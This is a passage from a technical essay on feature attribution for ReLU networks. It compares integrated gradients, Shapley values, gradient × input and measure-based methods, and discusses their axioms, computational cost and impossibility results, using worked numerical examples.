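A ReLU network has no second derivatives at its kinks, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the network by averaging its output over a small neighbourhood of each point. They apply the theorem to the smoothed network and then shrink the neighbourhood. The smoothed networks converge to the original, and if the attribution method is continuous in the model, their attributions converge to those of the original network.

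But the bound grows as the neighbourhood shrinks. In the running example, the slopes jump from (0, 0) to (2, 1) at the line 2x1 + x2 = 1, a change of length √5. If smoothing spreads the jump over a strip of width w, the curvature must reach at least √5/w somewhere in the strip, which is about 224 for w = 0.01. As w goes to zero, the bound becomes infinite and places no restriction on the ReLU network.

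The methods differ on the image networks with biases that Hesse and colleagues tested. They also differ on the running example, where gradient × input gives (2, 1), baseline Shapley gives (1.5, 0.5) and IG gives (1.33, 0.67).

Splitting the running example into its affine function at (1, 1) and a remainder, without any smoothing, shows where the differences come from:

ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) = (2x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x1 − x2)

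The affine part scores (2, 1) under any method that satisfies the first three premises. The remainder falls from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the input, so its scores must sum to −1. Shapley values split this into (−0.5, −0.5) and IG into (−0.67, −0.33), while gradient × input leaves the remainder out. Because the remainder never exceeds 1 in the box, continuity limits the length of its attribution to at most L. For Shapley values, L is 2, which is as large as the output.

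Other methods can split the remainder in any way at all. A path method moves from the baseline to the input along some path γ and credits each feature with the change in output due to that feature's own movement:

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt

IG is the path method for the straight line. Another path method follows the edges of the unit square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1). In the running example, the output rises by 1 on each edge, so this method's scores are (1, 1).

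The path can also circle the square first, going from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and back to (0, 0). On this circuit, x1 gains 1 and then loses 2, while x2 gains 1. One circuit makes the final scores (0, 2), and two make them (−1, 3). Circling the other way gives (2, 0), (3, −1) and so on, and averages of these methods give the pairs in between. All of these methods satisfy the four premises, including continuity, because their scores depend only on the outputs at the corners. The premises therefore allow any pair of scores that sums to 2.

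### Three contradictions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also call completeness and insensitivity overly restrictive because natural changes to the axioms lead to contradictions. They give three examples.

The first is to drop the baseline and require the scores to sum to f(x) itself. A model that always outputs 5 uses no features, so by insensitivity every score is zero, but the scores would have to sum to 5.

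Another change is to make insensitivity local, so that a feature scores zero if the function does not depend on it near the input. In the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x would then score zero at x = 2, but completeness with a zero baseline requires a score of 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove the same conflict using a step function. A user who wants scores to reflect only the model's behaviour near the input has to give up completeness.

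The third change concerns symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues require two interchangeable features to get equal scores if they have the same input value and the same baseline value. Strong symmetry requires equal scores whatever those values are. For x1 + x2 at (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the first three premises give scores of (3, 1), but strong symmetry and completeness give (2, 2).

These contradictions concern the altered axioms. Baseline Shapley values satisfy all the original axioms, so those are consistent. Strong symmetry also seems undesirable, because it would give an investor who put in $1 the same credit as one who put in $3.

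### IG's claim to be unique

Even if the axioms do not force gradient × input, they might still force IG. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that they do, claiming that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, insensitivity and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, also satisfy the axioms. Later papers refuted both uniqueness claims.

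The first step relied on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about sharing the cost of a project. Friedman proved that every method that satisfies the axioms is an average over monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. The theorem assumes that higher demand never lowers the total cost, that the cost function is smooth, and that nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, point out that neural networks break these assumptions.

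A network's output can fall as well as rise, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and then paths that turn back also satisfy the axioms. One such path, which circles the square twice, gives x1 a score of −1 in the running example, although raising x1 never lowers the output. No average over monotone paths could give x1 a negative score here. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not.

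*The many Shapley values for model explanation* claims that a different set of axioms singles out IG, and they found the same gap in that claim. They also corrected the claim that, when only one feature differs from the baseline and the output changes, completeness alone guarantees that feature a nonzero score. The guarantee holds for monotone path methods because they give unchanged features a score of zero, but another method could satisfy completeness by giving the whole score to an unchanged feature.

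Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. With this axiom, they recover Friedman's result for smooth models and extend it to ReLU networks, as long as the paths do not run along kinks.

The extra axiom narrows the possible scores. In the running example, a monotone path that crosses the line 2x1 + x2 = 1 at x1 = a, where a is between 0 and 1/2, gives the scores (2 − 2a, 2a). The possible scores therefore run from (2, 0) to (1, 1). IG and Shapley values both lie in this range. Gradient × input does not, because its scores sum to 3 rather than 2.

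Lerma and Lucas (2021) refuted the second step in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. Symmetry restricts the path only when two interchangeable features share both their input value and their baseline value, so a method can use curved paths otherwise. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 0.5) with a zero baseline, their curved path gives attributions of (0.317, 0.183), while IG gives (0.333, 0.167). Their formula is meant to keep every path monotone but fails when the two input values are far apart, as at (1, 0.1). A gentler bend would fix this. Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

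### Four ways to single out IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four uniqueness results that avoid these problems. Each adds assumptions strong enough to exclude Shapley values:

| Assumptions that leave only IG | Why baseline Shapley values do not qualify |
|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | They average over many paths |
| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | They can give equal scores to unequal contributions to a sum |
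| Completeness, linearity, insensitivity, symmetric monotonicity | They can give features with equal slopes different scores per unit of change |
| A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | They split a product equally, whatever the powers |

The first result holds because affine scale invariance makes every path a stretched copy of one path, from the point where all features are 0 to the point where they are all 1. At each end of that path, all features are equal, so symmetry forces it to be the diagonal. Without scale invariance, even a stronger symmetry axiom that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried was not enough.

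Symmetric monotonicity applies when, throughout the box between baseline and input, feature i's slope in one model never exceeds feature j's slope in another. It requires that i's score, divided by i's change from the baseline, not exceed the same ratio for j. A feature that does not change must score zero. In ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), both features always have the same slope, so at (1, 0.5) the first feature's score must be twice the second's. This holds for IG, but the Shapley values are equal. For ReLU networks, this result needs either non-decreasing positivity as well or a version of symmetric monotonicity that uses small differences instead of derivatives.

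The fourth result covers only analytic functions, which have convergent Taylor series, so it reaches ReLU networks only as limits of softplus networks.

How much these results favour IG depends on whether the added assumptions suit the task. Proportionality makes sense when investors pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it seems less natural for machine learning, where the features might be a patient's age and blood pressure. They doubt that there is a single best method, and think the distinctive axioms indicate where IG is preferable. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* treats the choice of path as the main question. It proves that, for a fixed smooth path that meets certain conditions, only the path-method formula satisfies its axioms, so a user who accepts them still has to justify the path.

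## Building attributions from indicator functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau use their criticism of the axioms to argue for starting from linearity alone, without completeness or insensitivity. They consider linearity reasonable for any method. Their criticism is not compelling for ReLU networks, but their approach does not depend on it and gives a simple description of a large family of methods.

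The construction starts with models simple enough that the right attribution scores seem clear, and uses those scores to build the scores of all other models. The simple models are indicator functions of boxes, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. All features range from 0 to 1. With two features, a box is a rectangle where x1 lies between a and b and x2 lies between c and d.

### Scoring one box

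The score that a method gives to a box's indicator function is an atomic attribution. As a first attempt, Taimeskhanov and Garreau give a feature a score of 1 if its value lies within the box's range for that feature, and 0 otherwise. They then multiply each score by the length of the box's other side:

score of x1 = d − c if a < x1 ≤ b, otherwise 0

score of x2 = b − a if c < x2 ≤ d, otherwise 0

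For a box where x1 runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and x2 from 0 to 0.9, x1 scores 0.9 and x2 scores 0.2 at (0.5, 0.5). The idea is that x2 falls within its range for most inputs, so the narrow condition on x1 better explains why the output is 1.

The lengths are meant to give the scores a sense of magnitude, but linearity also requires them. If a box is cut into a lower and an upper half, the indicator functions of the halves add up to the original one, so their scores must add up to the original score. Without the lengths, x1 would score 1 for the whole box and 1 for each half, which adds up to 2. With the lengths, each half contributes half the original score.

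### From boxes to a whole model

We can approximate a continuous model f by dividing the unit square into an n × n grid of boxes and replacing f in each box with its value at the box's lower left corner. The result is a weighted sum of indicator functions, so linearity determines its scores. Only boxes in the column containing the actual value of x1 contribute to the score of x1. Each contributes its corner value times 1/n, so the score is the average of the corner values in that column.

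For the running example at (1, 1), a grid with n = 10 gives the scores (1.25, 0.81), and n = 100 gives (1.475, 0.98). As n grows, the approximation approaches f everywhere in the square. If the method is continuous in the model, the scores approach

φ1 = ∫₀¹ f(x1, y) dy and φ2 = ∫₀¹ f(x, x2) dx.

At (1, 1), f(1, y) = 1 + y, which averages 1.5, and f(x, 1) = 2x, which averages 1, so the scores are (1.5, 1). They sum to 2.5, but the output is 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1), so completeness fails.

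Statisticians call these averages partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature while the others vary as they do in the data. The formulas above are the special case in which the other feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so we can call them the uniform choice.

The score of x1 depends only on x1. If x2 drops from 1 to 0, the output of the running example falls from 2 to 1, but the score of x1 stays at 1.5, which is now more than the output.

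### One measure per feature

Other atomic attributions lead to other methods. The only requirement is that when a box is cut into smaller boxes, their scores add up to the score of the original box. This is the defining property of a measure, which assigns a weight to each part of the input space. A measure can spread the weight evenly, like length or area, or put all of it on a single point (a point mass). A signed measure can also assign negative weights.

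In their Theorem 3.2, Taimeskhanov and Garreau choose one signed measure μ_j for each feature j and let it give the scores of the boxes. The measure may depend on the input x. If the method is linear and continuous in the model, the score of feature j for any continuous model is

φ_j = ∫ f(y) dμ_j(y),

a weighted total of the model's outputs. For the uniform choice, μ1 spreads a weight of 1 evenly along the line where the first feature equals x1, and μ2 does the same for the second feature.

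Conversely, Theorem 3.1 uses the Riesz–Markov theorem to show that every linear and continuous method has this form, with exactly one signed measure per feature. Choosing a method from this family therefore means choosing measures. Sarpong and Commey compare existing methods and reach a similar conclusion, that all of them depend on assumptions and a study should therefore report those assumptions along with the scores.

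Taimeskhanov and Garreau admit that continuity can seem a very strong requirement, but they point out that a linear method is automatically continuous if it never gives negative scores to a model with nonnegative outputs. To see why, suppose the outputs of f always lie between −δ and δ. Then δ + f and δ − f are both nonnegative, and so are their scores. By linearity, the size of f's score is at most δ times the score of the constant model 1, so a small change in the outputs can cause only a small change in the scores.

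### The formula for ReLU networks

On a ReLU network, the integral becomes a sum over linear regions. In region P, the network equals a_P·y + b_P, so the region contributes

∫_P (a_P·y + b_P) dμ_j(y) = μ_j(P) · (a_P·m_P + b_P),

where μ_j(P) is the weight of the region and m_P is its centre of mass under μ_j, the weighted average of its points. Adding up the regions gives Corollary 4.1:

φ_j = Σ_P μ_j(P) · (a_P·m_P + b_P).

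The corollary assumes that no weight is negative. Because linear regions are convex, each centre of mass then lies in its own region, and the bracket equals the network's output there. A region of any size therefore affects the result only through its weight and the output at its centre of mass.

For the running example at (1, 1), both lines lie in the region where the unit is on. Their centres are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), where the output is 1.5 and 1, so the formula again gives (1.5, 1). At (0, 0), the line for x2 crosses the boundary, and the unit is off for the first half of the line and on for the second. The second half has weight 0.5 and the output at its centre, (0.75, 0), is 0.5, so the score of x2 is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. The unit is never on along the line for x1, so the scores are (0, 0.25), whereas every method with a baseline gives (0, 0) because the input equals the baseline.

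Negative weights require more care because the weights in a region can sum to zero even when its contribution is not zero. For example, occlusion scores x2 with a weight of +1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (1, 0). Both points lie in the region where the unit is on, so the region's total weight is zero and it has no centre of mass. The intercept cancels, and the contribution is the slope times the distance between the points, 1 · 1 = 1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau give a correct general formula with a separate term for such regions. They also state that, when the regions are convex, the sum of weights times outputs at the centres works for signed measures, but in this example that sum would miss the entire score.

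The formula also covers decision trees and random forests. Their regions are already boxes, so the scores follow from linearity alone, without the limit or the continuity assumption.

### The cost of many regions

With two features, the measures of the uniform choice lie on lines, and a program like ExactLine can find every crossing. With d features, each measure covers a slice with d − 1 dimensions. Applying the formula then requires the volume and centre of mass of every region in the slice, and there are soon too many regions to list. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for networks with three or more hidden layers, even approximating the number of regions is hard in the worst case.

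Taimeskhanov and Garreau's software evaluates the model on a grid or, with many features, at random points (the Monte Carlo method), instead of listing the regions. The typical error of random sampling is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, whatever the number of features. For x1 in the running example, it is about 0.03 with 100 samples and 0.003 with 10,000. But each feature needs its own samples, because every sampled point must have that feature at its actual value. At 100 samples per pixel, an image with 10,000 pixels would require a million runs of the network.

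No algorithm is likely to compute these integrals quickly for every network. Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber (2025), in *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard*, translate logical formulas into ReLU networks with three hidden layers. If no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere. Otherwise, it outputs 1 near each satisfying assignment, so its integral is positive. Computing the integral accurately enough would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is famously hard. The same applies to the uniform choice, because if we add an unused feature to such a network, that feature's score equals the integral. Feischl and colleagues do give fast algorithms for networks with one hidden layer.

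They also argued that no algorithm could improve on the convergence rate of Monte Carlo for all networks. The argument relied on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that brute force is essentially the best way to solve satisfiability problems with long clauses. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. A month later, *Fast Quadrature of Neural Networks via #SAT* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2026) used the new algorithms to beat Monte Carlo asymptotically. The method encodes the network and a fine grid in a single logical formula, whose number of satisfying assignments gives the exact sum over the grid.

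The theoretical advantage has no practical value yet. For a network as small as the running example, their theorem guarantees a better rate than Monte Carlo only after more than 2^(2^4096) computing steps. An existing counting program was more accurate than Monte Carlo in two of their tests, which used functions that are zero on most of the input space. In the first, with eight inputs, only about one point in ten million had a positive output. The counting program's error was 1.5% after 3.9 seconds, while Monte Carlo's was 47.6% after 5.1 seconds. In the second, with 12 inputs, Monte Carlo never found a positive output, but the counting program's error was still 23.7%. Monte Carlo was more accurate in a third test, where the function had a bump in the middle of the box.

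### Methods that fit the framework

Taimeskhanov and Garreau recover three kinds of average for general models. The first is the conditional expectation, the average output over data in which feature j has the value x_j. In the second, each of the other features varies independently, with its own distribution. The third is partial dependence, in which the other features vary together as they do in the data. As with the uniform choice, the score of feature j does not depend on the other features' values at the input.

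Sarpong and Commey note that conditional and marginal averages agree only if the features are independent. Suppose that x1 and x2 are each uniform between 0 and 1 but always equal in the data. If x1 is 1, then x2 is also 1, so the conditional expectation for the running example is 2 for both features. Partial dependence combines x1 = 1 with every value of x2, including pairs that never occur, and still gives (1.5, 1). Conditional averages avoid unrealistic inputs but are harder to estimate.

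For linear models w·x, the framework also recovers the weights w_j and the products w_j·x_j. To get the products, Taimeskhanov and Garreau put a point mass of 1 at the input where feature j keeps its value and all other features are zero. The integral is then the model's output at that point, which is w_j·x_j.

Gradient × input and the point mass give the same products on linear models but differ on other models. The point mass still scores each feature by the output with all other features set to zero. For the running example at (1, 1), these outputs are f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) = 0, so the scores are (1, 0), while gradient × input gives (2, 1). Many measures give the products on linear models, so a method's scores there are not enough to identify its measure.

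To recover w_j itself, they spread a weight of 2 evenly along the axis of feature j, with all other features at zero. On a linear model, this gives twice the average of w_j·y between 0 and 1, which is w_j. An intercept distorts the result because it adds twice its value to each score. For example, the affine model 2x1 + x2 − 1 gets the scores (0, −1) instead of (2, 1). A weight of +1 where feature j is 1 and −1 where it is 0 would avoid this, because the intercept then cancels.

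Signed measures also include baseline Shapley values, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau do not list. With two features and a zero baseline, the score of x1 is

φ1 = ½ [f(x1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ [f(x1, x2) − f(0, x2)].

The measure for x1 therefore has point masses of +½ at (x1, 0) and (x1, x2), and −½ at (0, 0) and (0, x2). In the running example, the outputs at these four points are 1, 2, 0 and 0, so x1 scores 1.5. The corresponding masses for x2 give 0.5. With n features, each measure has masses at all 2^n combinations of input and baseline values. The positive masses sum to 1 and the negative masses to −1.

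LIME also fits if it uses weighted least squares on a fixed set of altered inputs, because its coefficients are then weighted sums of the model's outputs. The table compares the choices so far with two methods that have no measures.

| Method | Weights for feature j | Scores for the running example at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 1, spread evenly over inputs with the actual value of j | (1.5, 1) |
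| Conditional expectation, features always equal | 1, at the only input in the data with that value of j | (2, 2) |
| Measure for w_j·x_j | +1 with all other features at zero | (1, 0) |
| Measure for w_j | 2, spread evenly along the axis of j | (0.5, 0) |
| Occlusion | +1 at the input, −1 with j removed | (2, 1) |
| Baseline Shapley values | Positive where j has its input value, negative where it has its baseline value | (1.5, 0.5) |
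| IG | None | (4/3, 2/3) |
| Gradient × input | None | (2, 1) |

### Methods that do not fit

IG and gradient × input are linear in the model but not continuous in it. The small tooth that gave IG scores of (10, −10) gives gradient × input the same scores. No measure can reproduce this for ever steeper teeth, because a weighted total of tiny outputs is tiny unless the weights are unlimited. This problem does not arise for purely linear models, where a steep slope always produces a large output somewhere in the box. DeepLIFT does not fit because its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function, whereas an integral depends only on the function.

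The framework therefore leaves out most methods that use regional slopes directly. This is a serious limitation for a theory of attribution on ReLU networks, although one could also fault the methods for lacking continuity.

In *GRALIS*, Fanale (2026) proves a similar theorem that does include IG. Fanale writes each score as a weighted average of marginal contributions, which can be slopes along a path as well as differences between outputs. Continuity then means that models with similar contributions get similar scores, so a steep tooth no longer counts as a small change. However, the representation depends on which contributions a method uses, and is unique only once that choice is fixed. Fanale also says that Taimeskhanov and Garreau use the Riesz–Markov theorem to attribute a Taylor remainder, but they apply the theorem to the whole model and use the Taylor remainder in a separate argument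 about the axioms.

In *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) obtain gradients and the α-β rules of LRP by recasting the backward pass as a two-player game on an extended version of the network's graph. The attribution scores are integrals over the possible plays of the game. Unlike measures on the input space, the game can describe rules that depend on how the network is wired, because it is played on the graph.

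### Scores for unused features

The model f(x) = x1 is a simple test of the uniform choice. The score of x1 is its own value, and the score of x2 is 0.5, the average of x1 between 0 and 1. At x1 = 0.2 the scores are (0.2, 0.5), so x2 ranks first even though f does not depend on it.

If the features are related, conditional expectations can also give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. When x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, knowing x2 reveals x1, so both features get the same score even if the model uses only x1.

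Amoukou and Brunel argue that a sound local method should not give importance to a feature that has no influence on the output, such as one with a zero coefficient in a linear model. By this standard, the uniform choice fails on a very simple model. The value 0.5 can be interpreted as the output we should expect if we know only x2, but it is the same for every value of x2, so it gives no information about x2.

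The fault already appears in the score for a single box. If a box covers the full range of x2, its indicator function does not depend on x2, yet x2 still scores b − a. On the constant model 1, which uses no features, each feature's score is the total weight of its measure. When the weights are nonnegative, as Corollary 4.1 assumes, that total is zero only if the measure is zero everywhere. The only such method that satisfies insensitivity is therefore the one that gives every feature of every model a score of zero.

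Signed measures let us correct the scores by subtracting the model's average output over the whole box from each one. For f(x) = x1, the average is 0.5, so the scores become (x1 − 0.5, 0). For the running example, the average is 7/12, and the scores at (1, 1) go from (1.5, 1) to about (0.92, 0.42). Each score is now the expected output given one feature's value minus the expected output given no information. The scores at (1, 1) sum to 1.33, less than the 1.42 by which the actual output exceeds the average, because they leave out part of the features' joint effect.

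A method satisfies insensitivity if the weights for feature j cancel along every line on which only feature j varies. The weights for baseline Shapley values do, because each positive mass is matched by an equal negative mass at the point that differs only in that feature. Completeness requires the measures of all features to add up to a mass of +1 at the input and −1 at the baseline. Every continuous method that satisfies the axioms is thus a choice of measures, and the axioms can help narrow that choice. The framework is at least as useful for applying the axioms as for replacing them, though Taimeskhanov and Garreau present it as an alternative.

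### Choosing measures by recall

Without the axioms, a user needs another way to choose between measures. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest picking the measures that do best on an evaluation metric, and work out an example for linear models w·x. They count a feature as important if the absolute value of its weight exceeds a threshold β. Recall is the share of important features whose scores are at least α in absolute value. The measures have nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and they are the same for every input.

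For a linear model, the integral reduces to φ_j = w·m_j, where m_j is the centre of mass of feature j's measure. The search over all measures therefore becomes a search for one point per feature. Theorem 4.1 states that recall is highest when

|w·m_j| ≥ α for every important feature j,

while the centres for the other features can be anywhere. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest using this as a sanity check on a proposed measure.

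Recall is a weak check because it does not penalise high scores for unimportant features. For example, if w = (2, 0), β = 0.5 and α = 1, the model ignores x2. Spreading the weight evenly over the square for both features puts both centres at (0.5, 0.5), and both features score 1. Recall is perfect even though the scores do not distinguish x1 from the irrelevant x2.

Precision, the share of high-scoring features that are important, does penalise this. Measures with the highest precision do not always have the highest recall, although Taimeskhanov and Garreau claim they do. For w = (2, 1) and the same thresholds, both features are important. Centres at (1, 0) for x1 and (0, 0) for x2 give the scores (2, 0). Precision is perfect because the only high-scoring feature is important, but recall is one half.

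Taimeskhanov and Garreau acknowledge that their recall result requires knowing which features are truly important, and that it identifies only the centres of mass, which many different measures share. They also note that the best measures usually depend on the model. One can look for measures that suit a whole class of models, but there may not be any. For a linear model, the known weights already provide the information that the scores are meant to give.

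For ReLU networks, they propose treating the slopes a_P of each region as the truth and summing recall over all regions. This evaluates the measures on each region's linear model separately, as if that model applied to the whole box and had no intercept, and never uses the scores of the network itself. The sum also gives tiny and large regions equal weight. It is undefined for the running example, because both slopes are zero when the unit is off, which makes recall 0/0.

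## What attributions fail to say about behaviour

People often read an attribution as a guide to what the model would do if a feature changed. A loan applicant who sees a positive score for income may conclude that a higher income would help. If feature i changes by t and the input stays within one linear region P of a ReLU network, the output changes by exactly a_{P,i} · t, where a_{P,i} is the slope for feature i in P. If the input leaves P, that slope alone does not determine how the output changes.

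A network with one feature and two ReLU units is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1)

The output of a network with one input feature, x, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 0.5 at x = 1.5. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on two thirds of the path to x = 1.5 and −1 on the rest. The average slope is therefore 1/3, and the IG score is 1.5 × 1/3 = +0.5. Any other complete method gives the same score, because a single feature must account for the whole change in output. Gradient × input gives 1.5 × (−1) = −1.5.

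The two methods give opposite signs because they measure different changes. The IG score of +0.5 is the amount the output falls when x is set to 0, while the negative slope means that raising x slightly also lowers the output. The positive IG score therefore doesn't imply that raising x would raise the output. The table compares the actual change in output with two predictions, one from the slope at x = 1.5 and one from spreading the IG score evenly over the distance to the baseline.

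| New value of x | Actual change in output | Predicted from the slope | Predicted from the IG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 1.2 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| 0 | −0.50 | +1.50 | −0.50 |

The slope is exact down to the border at x = 1 and badly wrong below it. The IG score is right only for the comparison with the baseline, which is what it was designed for.

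Saturation causes a different misreading, in which readers take a high score to mean that raising the input would raise the output. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, IG gives x a score of 1, the whole output, but the slope is zero. Raising x does not change the output, and neither does lowering it by up to 1.

IG can also give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. At x = 2, the output of f is 0, the same as at the baseline. The rise and the fall cancel, so IG gives x a score of 0, even though every small change in x between 0 and 2 changes the output.

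### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that any complete and linear method can fail to improve on random guessing about a model's behaviour if the class of possible models is moderately rich. Such methods include IG and SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values in which absent features take random values from the data.

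Completeness can be defined relative to a baseline distribution, so that the scores must sum to f(x) minus the average output over that distribution. A single baseline is the special case where the distribution always gives the same input.

The proof applies linearity to models that are sums of one-feature functions, f1(x1) + f2(x2) and so on. On such a model, IG and SHAP both score feature j as f_j(x_j) minus the baseline average of f_j. This step needs insensitivity to unused features as well as completeness and linearity. Without insensitivity, a method for two features could score x1 by the model's partial derivative with respect to x1 and give x2 the rest of the required sum. That method would be complete and linear in the model, but its score for x1 would be exactly the slope.

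A model class is rich enough if a model's behaviour near x does not restrict its behaviour farther away. Piecewise-linear functions with a few pieces and ordinary neural networks both meet this condition. The baseline must also put some weight outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user sees the scores and chooses between two claims about the model, such as "a small increase in x_j raises the output" and "a small increase in x_j lowers the output". Choosing between these two claims is useful for algorithmic recourse, which means telling people how to change their features to get a better decision. To look for spurious features, the user would instead test whether the output responds to a feature at all.

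Two numbers measure how good a test is. Call the claims "raises" and "lowers". Sensitivity is the probability of answering "raises" when it is true, for whichever model in the class makes that probability lowest. Specificity is the same for "lowers". Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raises" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem states that no test based on the scores of a complete and linear method can do better:

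specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

### How the construction works

The idea behind the proof is to find models that behave differently near x but get the same scores. For the network f at x = 1.5, two others will do:

g(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

k(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

All three networks output 0 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1.5, so every complete method with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 0.5 in each. But near 1.5, f falls, g rises and k is flat. A test that uses only the score to decide whether increasing x raises or lowers the output has to treat f and g alike. If it answers "raises" with probability p, it is right about g with probability p and about f with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy across the two is 1/2, the same as guessing. The score is also the same for k as for f and g, so it doesn't show whether small changes to x affect the output at all.

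With a baseline distribution, the models need an adjustment far from x. Suppose the baseline is uniform between 0 and 2. The average output of f is then 0.5, so its score at 1.5 is 0. The average output of g is 0.25, so its score is 0.25, and a user could tell the two apart. Now add to g a tent-shaped bump that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. This takes three ReLU units:

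2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) + 2ReLU(x − 1)

The bump raises the average output of g to 0.5 without changing g above x = 1. Both networks now score 0, but their outputs still change in opposite directions at x = 1.5.

The same construction works for any two piecewise-linear behaviours near x_j. We add a bump outside that neighbourhood to one of the models and set its height so that the scores match. If there are other features, we add the same functions of them to both models. The two models then get identical scores for every feature, so even the whole attribution does not distinguish their behaviours near x_j.

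Baseline Shapley values and monotone path methods also satisfy the conditions. The construction applies to some methods that don't satisfy them, too. Occlusion gives the same scores as IG on sums of one-feature functions, as does DeepLIFT Rescale if the network has one hidden layer, so neither can distinguish f, g and k. The uniform choice of Taimeskhanov and Garreau can't distinguish them either, because its score is the output when there is only one feature.

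Gradient × input is not complete in networks with biases, so the theorem does not cover it. At 1.5 it gives −1.5 for f, 1.5 for g and 0 for k, and these signs are correct for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients correctly describe the model's behaviour when the changes are small enough. They also show that complete and linear methods can get the sign wrong on simple polynomials, so this error can occur without kinks. For example, 2x − x² has an IG score of +0.75 at x = 1.5, where its slope is −1.

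### Asking the model directly

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first and then querying the model. They also ran experiments on eight datasets, and they conclude that repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many more complex attribution methods once the task is concrete.

Running the network at x = 1.6 shows whether raising x from 1.5 to 1.6 increases the output of f. The output is 0.4, so it does not. Checking every change up to some size takes more runs, and the output could still change unexpectedly between the tested points. If the slope never exceeds L in size and the points are a distance s apart, the output anywhere between them differs from the output at the nearest point by at most L·s/2. For a ReLU network whose weights are available, ExactLine, the algorithm of Sotoudeh and Thakur, finds every place where the slopes change along a line. The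 highest and lowest outputs must occur at one of those places or at the ends, so a finite number of runs is enough to answer the question.

Direct queries require much more computation when many features may change together. Testing every combination of ten values for each of 20 features would take 10^20 runs. Direct queries also require the user to have a question already, but people often use attributions to find out what to ask.

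### Ways around the theorem

The main objection to the theorem is that it describes a worst case. Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over all the models in the class, so one badly behaved pair is enough to bring their sum down to 1. If trained networks rarely behave like f, a score could still be a useful guide most of the time. The theorem gives no estimate of how often attributions mislead. However, f and g have only one or two units each, so a user cannot dismiss the bad cases as exotic.

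Knowing more about the model can make the scores reliable. If the output never falls as x_j rises, as in the running example, a positive IG score for an increase from the baseline correctly indicates that raising x_j will not lower the output. Hesse and colleagues proved that, for networks without biases, IG scores with a zero baseline equal gradient × input, so dividing a feature's score by its value gives the exact slope. These networks are not rich in the required sense, because their behaviour near x determines their behaviour all the way back to zero.

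Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study this dependence on background knowledge in general. They assume that the user knows which class the model belongs to and has seen its output at x. An explanation is informative if it rules out some behaviour that this knowledge left possible. More precisely, for a random sample of inputs, there must be a positive probability that the explanation rules out some previously possible set of outputs on that sample.

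By this standard, even gradients are uninformative on the class of all differentiable functions. The proof takes any function that fits the known output and changes it only in a tiny ball around x, so that its gradient at x matches the reported one. The ball can be small enough to miss every input in the sample, so the gradient rules out no behaviour on those inputs. The proof still works if the slopes are bounded, or if the functions may differ from linear ones only by tiny wiggles. Gradients become informative once there is a limit on how fast the slopes can change.

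SHAP has the same difficulty with decision trees. Its scores at x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. Random inputs from a continuous distribution almost never share a feature value with x, so a tree of unlimited depth can fit any outputs on the sample and still produce the reported scores. SHAP is informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them does not remove the problem.

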